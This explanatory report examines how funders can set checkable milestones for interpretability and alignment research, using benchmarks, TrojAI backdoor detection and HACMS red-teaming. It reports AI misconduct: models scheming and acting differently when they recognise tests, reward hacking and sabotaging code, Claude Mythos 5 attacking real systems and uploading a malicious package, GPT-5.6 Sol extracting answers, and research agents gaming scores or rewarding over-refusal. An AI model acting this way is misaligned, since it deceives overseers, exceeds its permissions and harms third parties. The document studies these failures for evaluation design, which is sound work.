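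The other track concerns an intermediate quantity that researchers know the task depends on, such as the digit carried from one column to the next in an addition problem. The entrant says where and how the model represents it. The organisers then change that representation and check whether the answer changes as it should. For example, changing a carry from 0 to 1 should add ten to the result. Passing this test is closer to what people mean by understanding than producing a readable label is, because an explanation that merely sounds right will fail. A supervised method performed best in this track, and the latents of sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's raw activations.

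MIB would be harder than the older scores to pass without progress, but it also has weak points. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition that used the benchmark, combining several methods was particularly effective for finding circuits. Such a combination can be a real improvement, but it may add little understanding. In the competition's second track, more flexible trained components produced large gains. A flexible enough component might learn to compute the carried digit itself, and the test would then credit the tool with finding information that the model does not contain. A funder could guard against this by requiring the same tool to fail on a randomised model.

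The benchmark also gives no credit for a correct explanation of anything outside its four tasks, so a valuable discovery could count as a miss. It depends on tasks whose workings researchers already understand. A funder who worries about an unknown fault in a more capable model has no known answer to check an explanation against.

### Practical tasks with a simple baseline

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that use a jailbreak. They chose a task defined without reference to interpretability, reasoning that if autoencoders were going to help with ambitious problems later, the technique should already be useful for something.

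The team compared probes built from a few latents with a linear probe, about the simplest classifier available, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They expected the latent-based probes to ignore accidental regularities in the training data and so handle unfamiliar requests better. The team trained the classifiers on 4,046 examples with one set of jailbreaks and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with unseen jailbreaks. Some of the test requests only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

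The linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar requests. A single latent could not fit the training data well. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. Its score was less than 0.003 lower on familiar requests but 0.039 to 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so a reconstruction that looked almost perfect had dropped information the probe needed for unfamiliar requests.

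The autoencoders helped in one way that the score did not measure. They revealed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a classifier could have relied on question marks. The team cleaned the data, which also improved the linear probe, so the autoencoders contributed to the result of the baseline that beat them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could uncover such faults too. In a post about the same work, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline.

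The main way to pass a practical milestone without making progress is to compare the new method with a weak baseline. A team that chooses its own baseline rarely needs to falsify anything, and it may not notice that the baseline is weak. The milestone could instead require a separate group to develop the baseline, with its own budget and an incentive to outperform the team.

A useful method can also fail the test, and the DeepMind team and Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disagree about whether this happened to autoencoders. Marks argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not make a classifier generalise better, so the experiment tested a doubtful idea about classifiers and gave little evidence about autoencoders in particular. He thinks researchers have often picked tasks on which interpretability had no realistic advantage. The team replied that it also doubted autoencoders because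 several other practical attempts had failed, known faults had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived. It argued that good uses should not be so hard to find if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped.

Both points seem right, and they bear on different decisions. One failed task is weak evidence against a method, especially when the baseline scores 0.999 and leaves almost no room for improvement. Repeated failures on tasks that the method's supporters helped choose are much stronger evidence. Smith and colleagues took this view, saying that their own results would not have been enough to change course. They gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept using autoencoders as a tool.

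Marks describes a kind of task that would suit interpretability better. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies but relies on gender, and nobody has data in which gender and profession vary independently. Ordinary retraining can't correct this without such data, but a researcher who can find the gender latents can switch them off. His group demonstrated this successfully, but someone later found that deleting gendered words also did well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still thinks interpretability could solve the general problem when almost nothing else can. A milestone for such work would have to use a case where a simple method like deleting words has already failed.

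### The pragmatic position and its critics

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had adopted these lessons as a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, describes the team's move over the previous year away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which tries to work out a network's whole mechanism. The team now picks problems that it thinks matter for the safe development of highly capable AI and measures its progress on proxy tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Earlier in 2025, introducing an interview with him, the podcast host Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead", because he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

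Google DeepMind allows both focused projects, which start from a proxy task, and exploratory ones, which start from an interesting observation and use a proxy task at the end to check the finding. Researchers can get lost in detail when exploring, so the team advises setting a time limit. It also advises trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing a new technique only when those have failed.

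This comes close to a scheme of milestones, with the proxy task as the measure, the simple methods as the baseline, and the time limit as the deadline. But it has no outside tester, and the researchers choose their own tasks. That is reasonable for a team that wants to learn, but it leaves a funder exposed to the weak-baseline problem. A funder that adopted the policy would probably want someone else to approve the task and run the baseline.

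Critics object to judging success by a downstream score. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* accepts that measurable results are appealing when safety work feels urgent, since the alternative is a slow bet that real understanding will pay off in ways nobody can specify. But it regards the compromise of keeping interpretability tools and judging them by a chosen metric as broken in a way that is easy to miss. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about the building contractor gives one reason to agree. Improving a probe's score on harmful requests takes weeks and is easy to credit, while explaining why the probe works may take years, so researchers who must show a gain before a deadline will tend to put off the explanation.

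The other objection is that ambitious interpretability has a larger potential payoff. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious work could one day yield guarantees, such as certainty that an AI system is honestly reporting its beliefs. It finds no equivalent for the pragmatic approach, which looks like a modest boost to existing safety methods. On this view, comparing the two on today's tasks is misleading, because ambitious work may produce nothing useful until it succeeds, and a lack of early results doesn't show whether it will.

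This reply is weak because it could be used to defend every long-term project equally well, including those that will never work. Marks offers a rough test. He doubts that complete, highly accurate interpretability is much more useful than approximate interpretability, so if the field is ever going to be useful, crude versions of it should already help. People who want guarantees will reject this test because a guarantee has to hold every time. The two sides disagree about whether partial understanding has some value, and no existing benchmark settles the question.

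Full reverse-engineering can still be measured, however. A funder could hold a team to Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, which is based on predicting behaviour. The team would write down a final explanation of one behaviour. An outsider would then choose inputs and compare predictions made from the explanation with those of someone who had seen only the model's answers. This milestone would suit a small mechanism in a small model, but it would not show whether the approach can scale to a large model, which the ambitious case depends on.

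### Anthropic's target for 2027

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The goal has a date and a loose threshold ("most"), but it does not specify a measure, a baseline or who would do the testing. The date is also ambiguous, because "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, which as of October 2026 are less than three months and nearly fifteen months away.

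"Reliably" has to cover false alarms as well as detections. Suppose a company checks a model for 1,000 possible problems, of which 10 are real. A tool that catches 90% of real problems and wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so about five in six alarms will be false. AuditBench allows ten guesses at a single planted behaviour, so if the guesses differ, at least nine are wrong. That many wrong guesses would be harmful in a release decision, though they are harmless in research.

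Checking whether interpretability finds "most" of a model's problems requires knowing how many there are, and nobody does. Testers can plant a known number of problems, but this assumes that planted problems resemble natural ones. Alternatively, two teams can search the same model separately. If behavioural testers find 20 problems without interpretability, and the interpretability team has independently found 8 of those 20, a fair estimate is that interpretability detects 40% of all problems. This assumes that the problems one team misses are unrelated to those the other misses. Some problems are probably hard for both teams to find, so the true share would be lower.

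A checkable milestone might read: *By 31 December 2027, on a frontier model that the team did not help to train, interpretability tools detect more than half of the problems that outside testers planted and more than half of those that a separate behavioural team found. At most half of the tools' alarms are false. The tools also find some problems that the best behavioural methods miss.* The last requirement matters most to a funder, because a tool that finds only what ordinary testing finds adds cost without improving safety. The false-alarm limit is a judgement, and a company with more engineers could accept a higher one.

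Someone outside Anthropic would also have to judge such a result, because Anthropic made the promise. But that person would need access to the model's internal activations and perhaps to its weights, the learned values that companies guard most closely. Without that access, they would have to rely on what Anthropic's staff chose to show.

Published results in late 2026 fall short of the target. AuditBench is the closest test, and even on its easiest type of model, an investigator with interpretability tools failed more often than it succeeded. These results come from one base model and one automated investigator, so Anthropic may do better internally with its own tools and staff. Its published goals give little evidence of this, since the company has retired its goal of using interpretability in its alignment assessments.

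## Milestones for training models to behave as intended

Most alignment training aims to change a model's behaviour, so the obvious milestone is a target rate for some behaviour. A team might promise to *cut the rate at which the model deceives its users on test X from 10% to 1% by month 12*. This milestone has a measure, a baseline, a threshold and a date, and anyone who can run the test can check whether the team met it. But the team could meet it with a model that refuses most requests, has learned the format of test X, or behaves better when it recognises a test. Even without these problems, meeting the milestone would be weaker evidence than it seems.

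### How much a clean test can prove

Suppose the team does better than it promised, and the model does not misbehave once in 1,000 trials. Let p be the chance of failure in a single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of 1,000 clean ones is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

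If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% a trial, or 3,000 failures in a million uses, at 95% confidence. For any large number n of clean trials, this upper bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A team that wants to claim at most one failure in a million uses therefore needs about three million clean trials. A rate of 3,000 failures in a million may be tolerable for flattery but not for deleting a customer's records.

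Independence is a strong assumption. Testers often write a few scenarios and run each one many times. If the 1,000 trials are 20 scenarios run 50 times each, and the model either always or never misbehaves in a given scenario, the test effectively has only 20 trials, and the bound rises to about 14%.

The bound also holds only for situations like those in the test. Suppose 1% of real use consists of long agentic tasks, in which the model acts through software tools over many steps, and the test contains none. If the model fails in a tenth of these tasks, a million uses would produce 1,000 failures, and running more trials of the same test would not reveal any of them.

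### Evaluation awareness and the anti-scheming study

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a test unlike real use even when the tasks are the same. This complicates the best-known attempt to train models not to scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published the study in September 2025. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the work, the training reduced scheming in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini about thirtyfold.

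Evaluation awareness rose during the same training. Hobbhahn (2025), of Apollo Research, says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that some of the alignment training at least doubled it, even though the team had filtered out training examples that contained such awareness.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports two experiments on whether o3's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. When researchers removed the passages in the model's written reasoning that referred to a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

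If awareness had the same effect on the trained models as in these experiments, it would account for a little less than a halving of the rate, and most of the thirtyfold fall would have another cause. But Hobbhahn points out that deleting the visible remarks may leave other traces of awareness in place. Training may also have strengthened the link between recognising a test and behaving well. The true effect could therefore be considerably larger than the experiments suggest.

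A second set of results from the study is less impressive. AI News reports that the same training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2% on realistic chat prompts, some of which tempted the model to claim it had finished a task when it had not. The two tests used different methods, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a funder would have seen either a thirtyfold fall or a halving, depending on which test the milestone specified, and would have drawn different conclusions from each.

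Evaluation awareness can also rise for reasons unrelated to an alignment team's work. Hobbhahn describes a large training run to improve a model's capabilities, during which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The later version regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. If a project measures its baseline on an early model and its result on a later one, the measured rate of bad behaviour may fall because the later model recognises more tests, and the team may not know this.

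Counting how often a model mentions a test does not solve the problem. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A team that tracked only disclosures would have reported a large improvement.

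The gap between those figures affects the zero-failure bound. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 clean trials and discards the 23 in which the model mentions a test. The other 977 still give an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. But if the model recognised the test in 800 trials and behaved well for that reason, only 200 are informative, and the bound rises to about 1.5%, or up to 15,000 failures in a million uses. This is a pessimistic case, since a model that can identify a test may not always consider whether it is being tested while it works.

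### Clean in chat, harmful in action

In late 2025, Anthropic researchers reported giving a model knowledge of ways to cheat on coding tasks, then training it in some of the company's real training environments where cheating was possible. The model learned to reward-hack and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempts to sabotage code. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well on chat-style tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. A team whose milestone was based on chat-style tests would have met it despite the remaining misalignment, because the safety training and the tests used the same format.

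Anthropic's own release testing later had a similar gap. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's pre-release audits had found no signs of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real.

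Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, and continued its attack. This is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will recognise a test and behave well. When researchers replayed the transcript with edits that made the real setting clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous.

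Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the exercise, and the rate of harmful actions in it is the obvious candidate for a milestone. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The drop is encouraging, but Anthropic interprets it cautiously because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. It is therefore unclear how they would act on a real network that they mistook for a simulation, which is the situation that caused the harm.

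### A result decided by the scoring rule

Even when everyone agrees on the test and the transcripts, the rule for scoring them can decide the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

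| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which made the interval in the second row wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. If a safety plan required extra precautions above a horizon of 24 hours, the model would need them under the other two rules but not under the standard rule.

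METR was measuring capability, but alignment tests raise similar questions. Testers must decide whether a model that starts to deceive a user and then corrects itself has failed, and whether a refusal to answer counts as good behaviour or as missing data. A milestone should include rules for such cases, written before anyone sees the results, because people who know which rule produces a pass will find it hard to choose impartially.

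An alignment programme can measure how often a model cheats, but the rate alone does not show whether a fall means that the model behaves better or that it hides its cheating better. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It was still somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection.

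### When AI agents pursue the score

In two 2026 experiments, Anthropic used AI agents as automated alignment researchers, which optimised an alignment score for days at a time. In the April experiment, the agents scored 0.97 at training a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. Anthropic chose this problem because, unlike most alignment problems, it has a single objective measure of success.

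*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how agents exploited the scoring. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. The researchers kept the correct test answers on a remote server, and the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents changed their prediction on a single case and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. On a separate set of coding problems, agents were supposed to have the strong model judge whether a program was correct, but they ran the program instead.

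Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, so they do not explain the 0.97. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten across hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

The winning method partly worked on new kinds of task, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still about twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding.

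The second experiment, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe in detail, covered ten alignment failures with public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.9 has closed 0.75 of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents' target was the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks for the same failure. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a benchmark with no improvement reduces the whole score to zero. An agent therefore cannot do well by perfecting the easiest benchmark and ignoring the others.

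For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours per idea to propose training methods for seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues do not regard the comparison as direct. The agents' figure is also somewhat too high because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

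After each run, an AI monitor searched the agents' records for cheating and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

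Side effects were a larger problem than cheating. The easiest way to make a model look safer is to make it refuse more. In one run, the agents were scored only on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Methods that failed a separate check on unnecessary refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, while methods that passed closed 28.6%. A milestone based on HarmBench alone would have favoured models that refused unnecessarily.

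A check on general ability could miss a loss of about 10 points. A method failed only if the model became significantly worse on one of three capability tests, and with 200 to 300 questions per test this meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed, although they all lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. A milestone that requires "no significant loss of capability" should therefore specify the largest loss the test can miss.

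These experiments suggest that progress on an alignment problem with a well-designed score has become fast and cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding computing for training, while their human researchers received $150. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. A fixed threshold on a public benchmark is now a poor target for a two-year human project unless the funder also checks what agents can achieve on it in a week.

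The experiments provide much less evidence about problems that nobody can yet score. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or too mild in current models to have attracted attention, though they could become dangerous in more capable models. A programme that pays for scored progress will tend to favour work on failures that researchers already understand.

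### Remedies and their costs

Testing on situations that the team did not optimise for is probably the easiest protection, and Chen and colleagues show how much it matters. They had agents optimise for a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model processes. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two unseen benchmarks for the same failure, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). When the agents optimised for several benchmarks at once, the leading method beat the untrained model on an unseen benchmark for each of the ten failures tested.

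Extra tests take work to build, and each use makes them less reliable as independent checks. Chen and colleagues used their unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so it was no longer an independent check on that choice. They needed another test, an audit in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios. Sealing a test slows this loss of reliability but makes the test harder to run. Unseen cases can also share the flaws of the original ones. In the April experiment, methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also worked on the unseen test problems.

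Deliberately misaligned test models can show whether a test would catch a bad model. If it would not, a clean result means little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model hides a serious fault, and the test never flags a sound model. AuditBench's investigator found 35.5% of planted behaviours with chat alone. If the test catches faulty models at that rate, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden fault to 6.7%. At the 58.0% rate achieved with the best tool, the chance falls to 4.5%, but even that would not justify much confidence.

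Building models with planted faults takes time and computing power, and the detection rate measured on them applies only to similar faults. Models like the one in Anthropic's late-2025 study may be more realistic, because their misalignment grew out of reward hacking rather than being inserted directly. But developers have less control over which fault appears in these models, so testers have to work out what is wrong before they can say whether a test has found it.

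Repeating the test on the next model checks whether a result lasts. UK AISI did something similar when it tested whether Claude models sabotage AI safety research, running pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 alongside the earlier Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It had expanded the tests since publishing early results in November 2025, so earlier scores would not have been a fair comparison. Repeating a test requires continued access to the older models as well as the new ones, and the result arrives late, possibly after the project has ended.

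A failure to transfer can also be hard to interpret. When one of the agents' top methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise, Wen and colleagues suspected their adaptation of the method, because they had tried only one simple way of obtaining the model's own judgements. A funder who pays only if the method works on the next model should also decide how much effort the team may put into adapting it.

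The last remedy is to measure evaluation awareness alongside behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in simulated work at an AI company, examining whether they sabotaged research and how well they could distinguish tests from real use. Evaluators can learn more when they can also examine a model's internal activity. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic's analysis of such activity in Claude Mythos Preview found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with awareness in that model and in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Few outside evaluators have the access needed for such experiments, and Apollo Research argues that companies should provide it.

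More realistic tests would reduce the need for these measurements, but they take longer to build. Hobbhahn describes a scenario about a successor to one of OpenAI's o4-mini models. The model being tested kept responding that the next system had to be GPT-5 and that "o4" did not exist, so the evaluators had to rewrite the scenario to fit these false claims. Even with more realistic tests, a team should not receive credit for lowering awareness, because the easiest way to do so is to train the model to stop mentioning it. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy could make awareness less visible without making it less common.

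When a model is highly aware that it may be in a test, testers may have to report that they learned little. In January 2026, Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misalignment. But according to a passage Ivanov quotes from Anthropic's report, the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so Apollo Research did not think it could gain much evidence either way without substantial further experiments. A pass/fail milestone would have recorded a pass. Such milestones need a third, inconclusive outcome, with an agreed level of awareness that triggers it and money set aside for the extra experiments.

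## Tests that the research team can neither see nor grade

Many of the ways a team can pass a milestone without making progress depend on knowing the test cases in advance. In a sealed test, someone outside the team holds the cases or the answers, and usually does the grading. Two US research agencies built programmes around outside tests, one on AI models and the other on drone and helicopter software. AI researchers have since adopted a smaller version, in which auditors search a model for a fault that someone else has planted.

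### How a sealed test works

In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI, a programme to detect trojans, or hidden backdoors, in finished AI models. A trojaned model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that an attacker has chosen. SIGNAL Media gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians but treats anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The programme assumed that the buyer of a model cannot see how the supplier trained it.

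*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes the test procedure. For each round, testers led by NIST, the US standards agency, trained a set of models and planted trojans in roughly half of them. They released a training group of these models to the public so research teams could develop detectors on it. They kept a test group and a holdout group on NIST's computers, and NIST used the holdout group to check the test results.

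A research team then submitted a program instead of a list of answers. It packed its detector into a single file, which NIST ran on a machine without internet access. For each hidden model, the detector returned a probability that the model contained a trojan. NIST calculated the score and posted it on a public leaderboard. The researchers never received the hidden models, so they could not inspect them by hand to work out the answers. Research code often needs its author nearby when it runs, so NIST had to provide a separate trial server where teams could find bugs.

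Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours. The limit matters because every score gives the team some information about the hidden models, even if nobody deliberately exploits it, as Anthropic's agents did. A detector that guesses at random on 100 models will average 50%, but if the team submits new guesses twice a day for 30 days, its best score will typically be about 62%. A team with a real method can gain in the same way by keeping every change that raises its score, including some that help only on those particular models.

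The holdout group guards against this because teams do not get regular feedback on it. The random guesser's 62% would fall back to about 50% on the holdout models. Several teams also met the success criterion on the holdout models after the first round, and NIST concluded in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test. Testers also compared test and holdout results for some teams in the February 2021 round. Those teams often did better on the public training models than on the hidden ones, but no better on the test group than on the holdout group, so little information had leaked through the leaderboard, at least in the cases they checked.

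### TrojAI's targets and results

The first measure was cross-entropy, which penalises a detector for assigning a low probability to the correct answer. The penalty for each model is −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that, 0.345.

This measure rewarded cautious probabilities as well as good detection. A detector that classifies 90 of 100 models correctly but gives every answer a probability of 99.9% scores 0.69, the same as guessing, because its ten mistakes are penalized so heavily. If it gives the same answers a probability of 90%, it scores 0.33 and meets the target. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent significant time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values.

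The programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a trojaned model a higher score than a clean one. Both versions of the detector score 0.9 on that measure. The effort was not entirely wasted, because well-calibrated probabilities are useful to a buyer, but IARPA mainly wanted to know whether the detectors could tell trojaned models from clean ones.

The testers built 19,264 models over the programme, moving from image classifiers to text, game-playing agents, malware detectors and large language models. The two dominant approaches were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's learned values. It is fast, but its performance fell as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to reconstruct the trigger. It takes far more computation, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably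 the most successful approach in the competition.

In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to removing trojans as well as finding them. A method that destroys the model also removes the trojan, so the testers multiplied two quantities:

fidelity = (share of the trojan's success rate removed) × (share of normal accuracy kept)

If a method removes 80% of the trojan's success rate but keeps only half of the model's accuracy, its fidelity is 0.4. In a late 2024 round on language models, the best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of about 0.52. Another entry left the triggers working only 40.5% of the time, the lowest rate in the round, but its models scored 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no better than guessing, so its fidelity was only 0.30. Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a trojan remains an unsolved problem.

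Detectors often failed to carry over from one round to another. The testers reran the detectors from three rounds of image classification on the models from all three. One of the strongest teams, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, had these results with its better entries:

| Detector submitted in | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Good | Slight transfer | Poor |
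| December 2020 | Good | Good | Poor |
| February 2021 | Good | Fair | Good |

Reese and colleagues count the last row as a success, because the team's later detectors handled a wider range of models. But the detectors worked much better on earlier rounds than on later ones. After the first round, NIST announced that it would publish the hidden models. If it did the same after the next two rounds, the team could have used the older models while building its February 2021 detector. A buyer needs a detector that works on models nobody has built yet. A funder who wants that should score each detector on the following round as well as its own.

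Later work similarly found that detectors were robust to changes in model architecture but extremely sensitive to the type of trigger and to training details such as the learning rate. Techniques that worked for images often failed for text. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, but combinations that improved the test score did not always do better on the holdout models. NIST warned on its website that leaderboard scores indicate performance only on the specific dataset tested.

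Reese, the programme manager, told SIGNAL Media that the teams had produced more than 150 publications. That number measures activity. The results were less favourable when the reruns tested whether the methods worked.

### How many sealed models a test needs

Sealed cases take a lot of resources to produce. A TrojAI round on image classifiers could include hundreds of hidden models, but the April 2024 round on language models had only 12 in its test group. A detector that works can easily go unrecognized in a small test.

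Suppose a funder wants to tell a detector that is right 70% of the time from one that flips a coin. Half of the models have a planted flaw, and the detector answers yes or no for each. The funder accepts a 5% chance of passing a coin-flipper and wants an 80% chance of passing the real detector. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842. The number of models, n, must be large enough that the two ranges of likely scores barely overlap:

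n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 36.5

The funder therefore needs about 37 models, and the pass mark is 24 correct answers. A coin-flipper reaches 24 about 5% of the time.

With only 12 models, the pass mark would have to be 10 correct, because random guessing gets 9 or more right about 7% of the time. A detector that is right 70% of the time would get 10 or more right only about once in four attempts. TrojAI's 12 models were still enough to identify excellent detectors. Four teams ranked every trojaned model above every clean one, which would happen by chance about once in 924 attempts if six of the 12 had trojans.

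A coin is also the easiest baseline to compare against. If an existing method is right 60% of the time, the funder needs about 142 models to show that 70% is better, and about 548 if the existing method reaches 65%. If the existing method improves, a test can therefore become too small and its threshold too easy.

These figures assume that the team submits once. A coin-flipper who makes 20 independent attempts at the 37-model test has a 64% chance of passing at least once. The funder can divide the allowed 5% chance of a false pass among the 20 attempts, but then needs about 80 models to give the real detector the same chance of passing. As with repeated runs of one scenario, models built in the same way from the same original are not fully independent, so the effective number of cases can be much smaller than the number of models.

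### Proof and attack in DARPA's HACMS programme

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested software by having experts attack it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the programme's researchers used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software meets a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The programme's vehicles included a small quadcopter, whose design was public, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

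Before the researchers changed anything, a red team of professional security testers spent six weeks attacking the vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, crash the operator's computer and take control. This first attack provided a baseline and showed that the red team could find faults. Without it, a later failure to break in might have meant only that the attackers were weak.

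The programme had three phases of 18 months, and the red team attacked again at the end of each. In the first phase, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software. They proved that it was safe from attacks that corrupt its memory, that it would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender, and that any valid message that reached it would eventually affect the motors. The red team had six weeks and all the source code and design documents, and it could not break in.

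The second phase included unverified software, as most real systems do. The researchers used seL4, a verified operating-system core, to separate a camera application from the flight-critical software. This time the red team started with full control of the camera's part of the system. It destroyed the camera application but could not escape that part or disturb the flight. The third phase added a verified limit on where the aircraft could fly. In the final demonstration, neither a maintenance worker who loaded malicious software nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

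HACMS did not need to keep its vehicles secret, because the attackers invented their own attacks and so there was no answer key for the research team to learn in advance. But the result depends on the attackers' skill and on the rules. The red team could not use hardware attacks or physical access, and the proofs did not protect against radio jamming. After the first phase, the quadcopter also lacked some of its original functions, including about a fifth of its satellite navigation.

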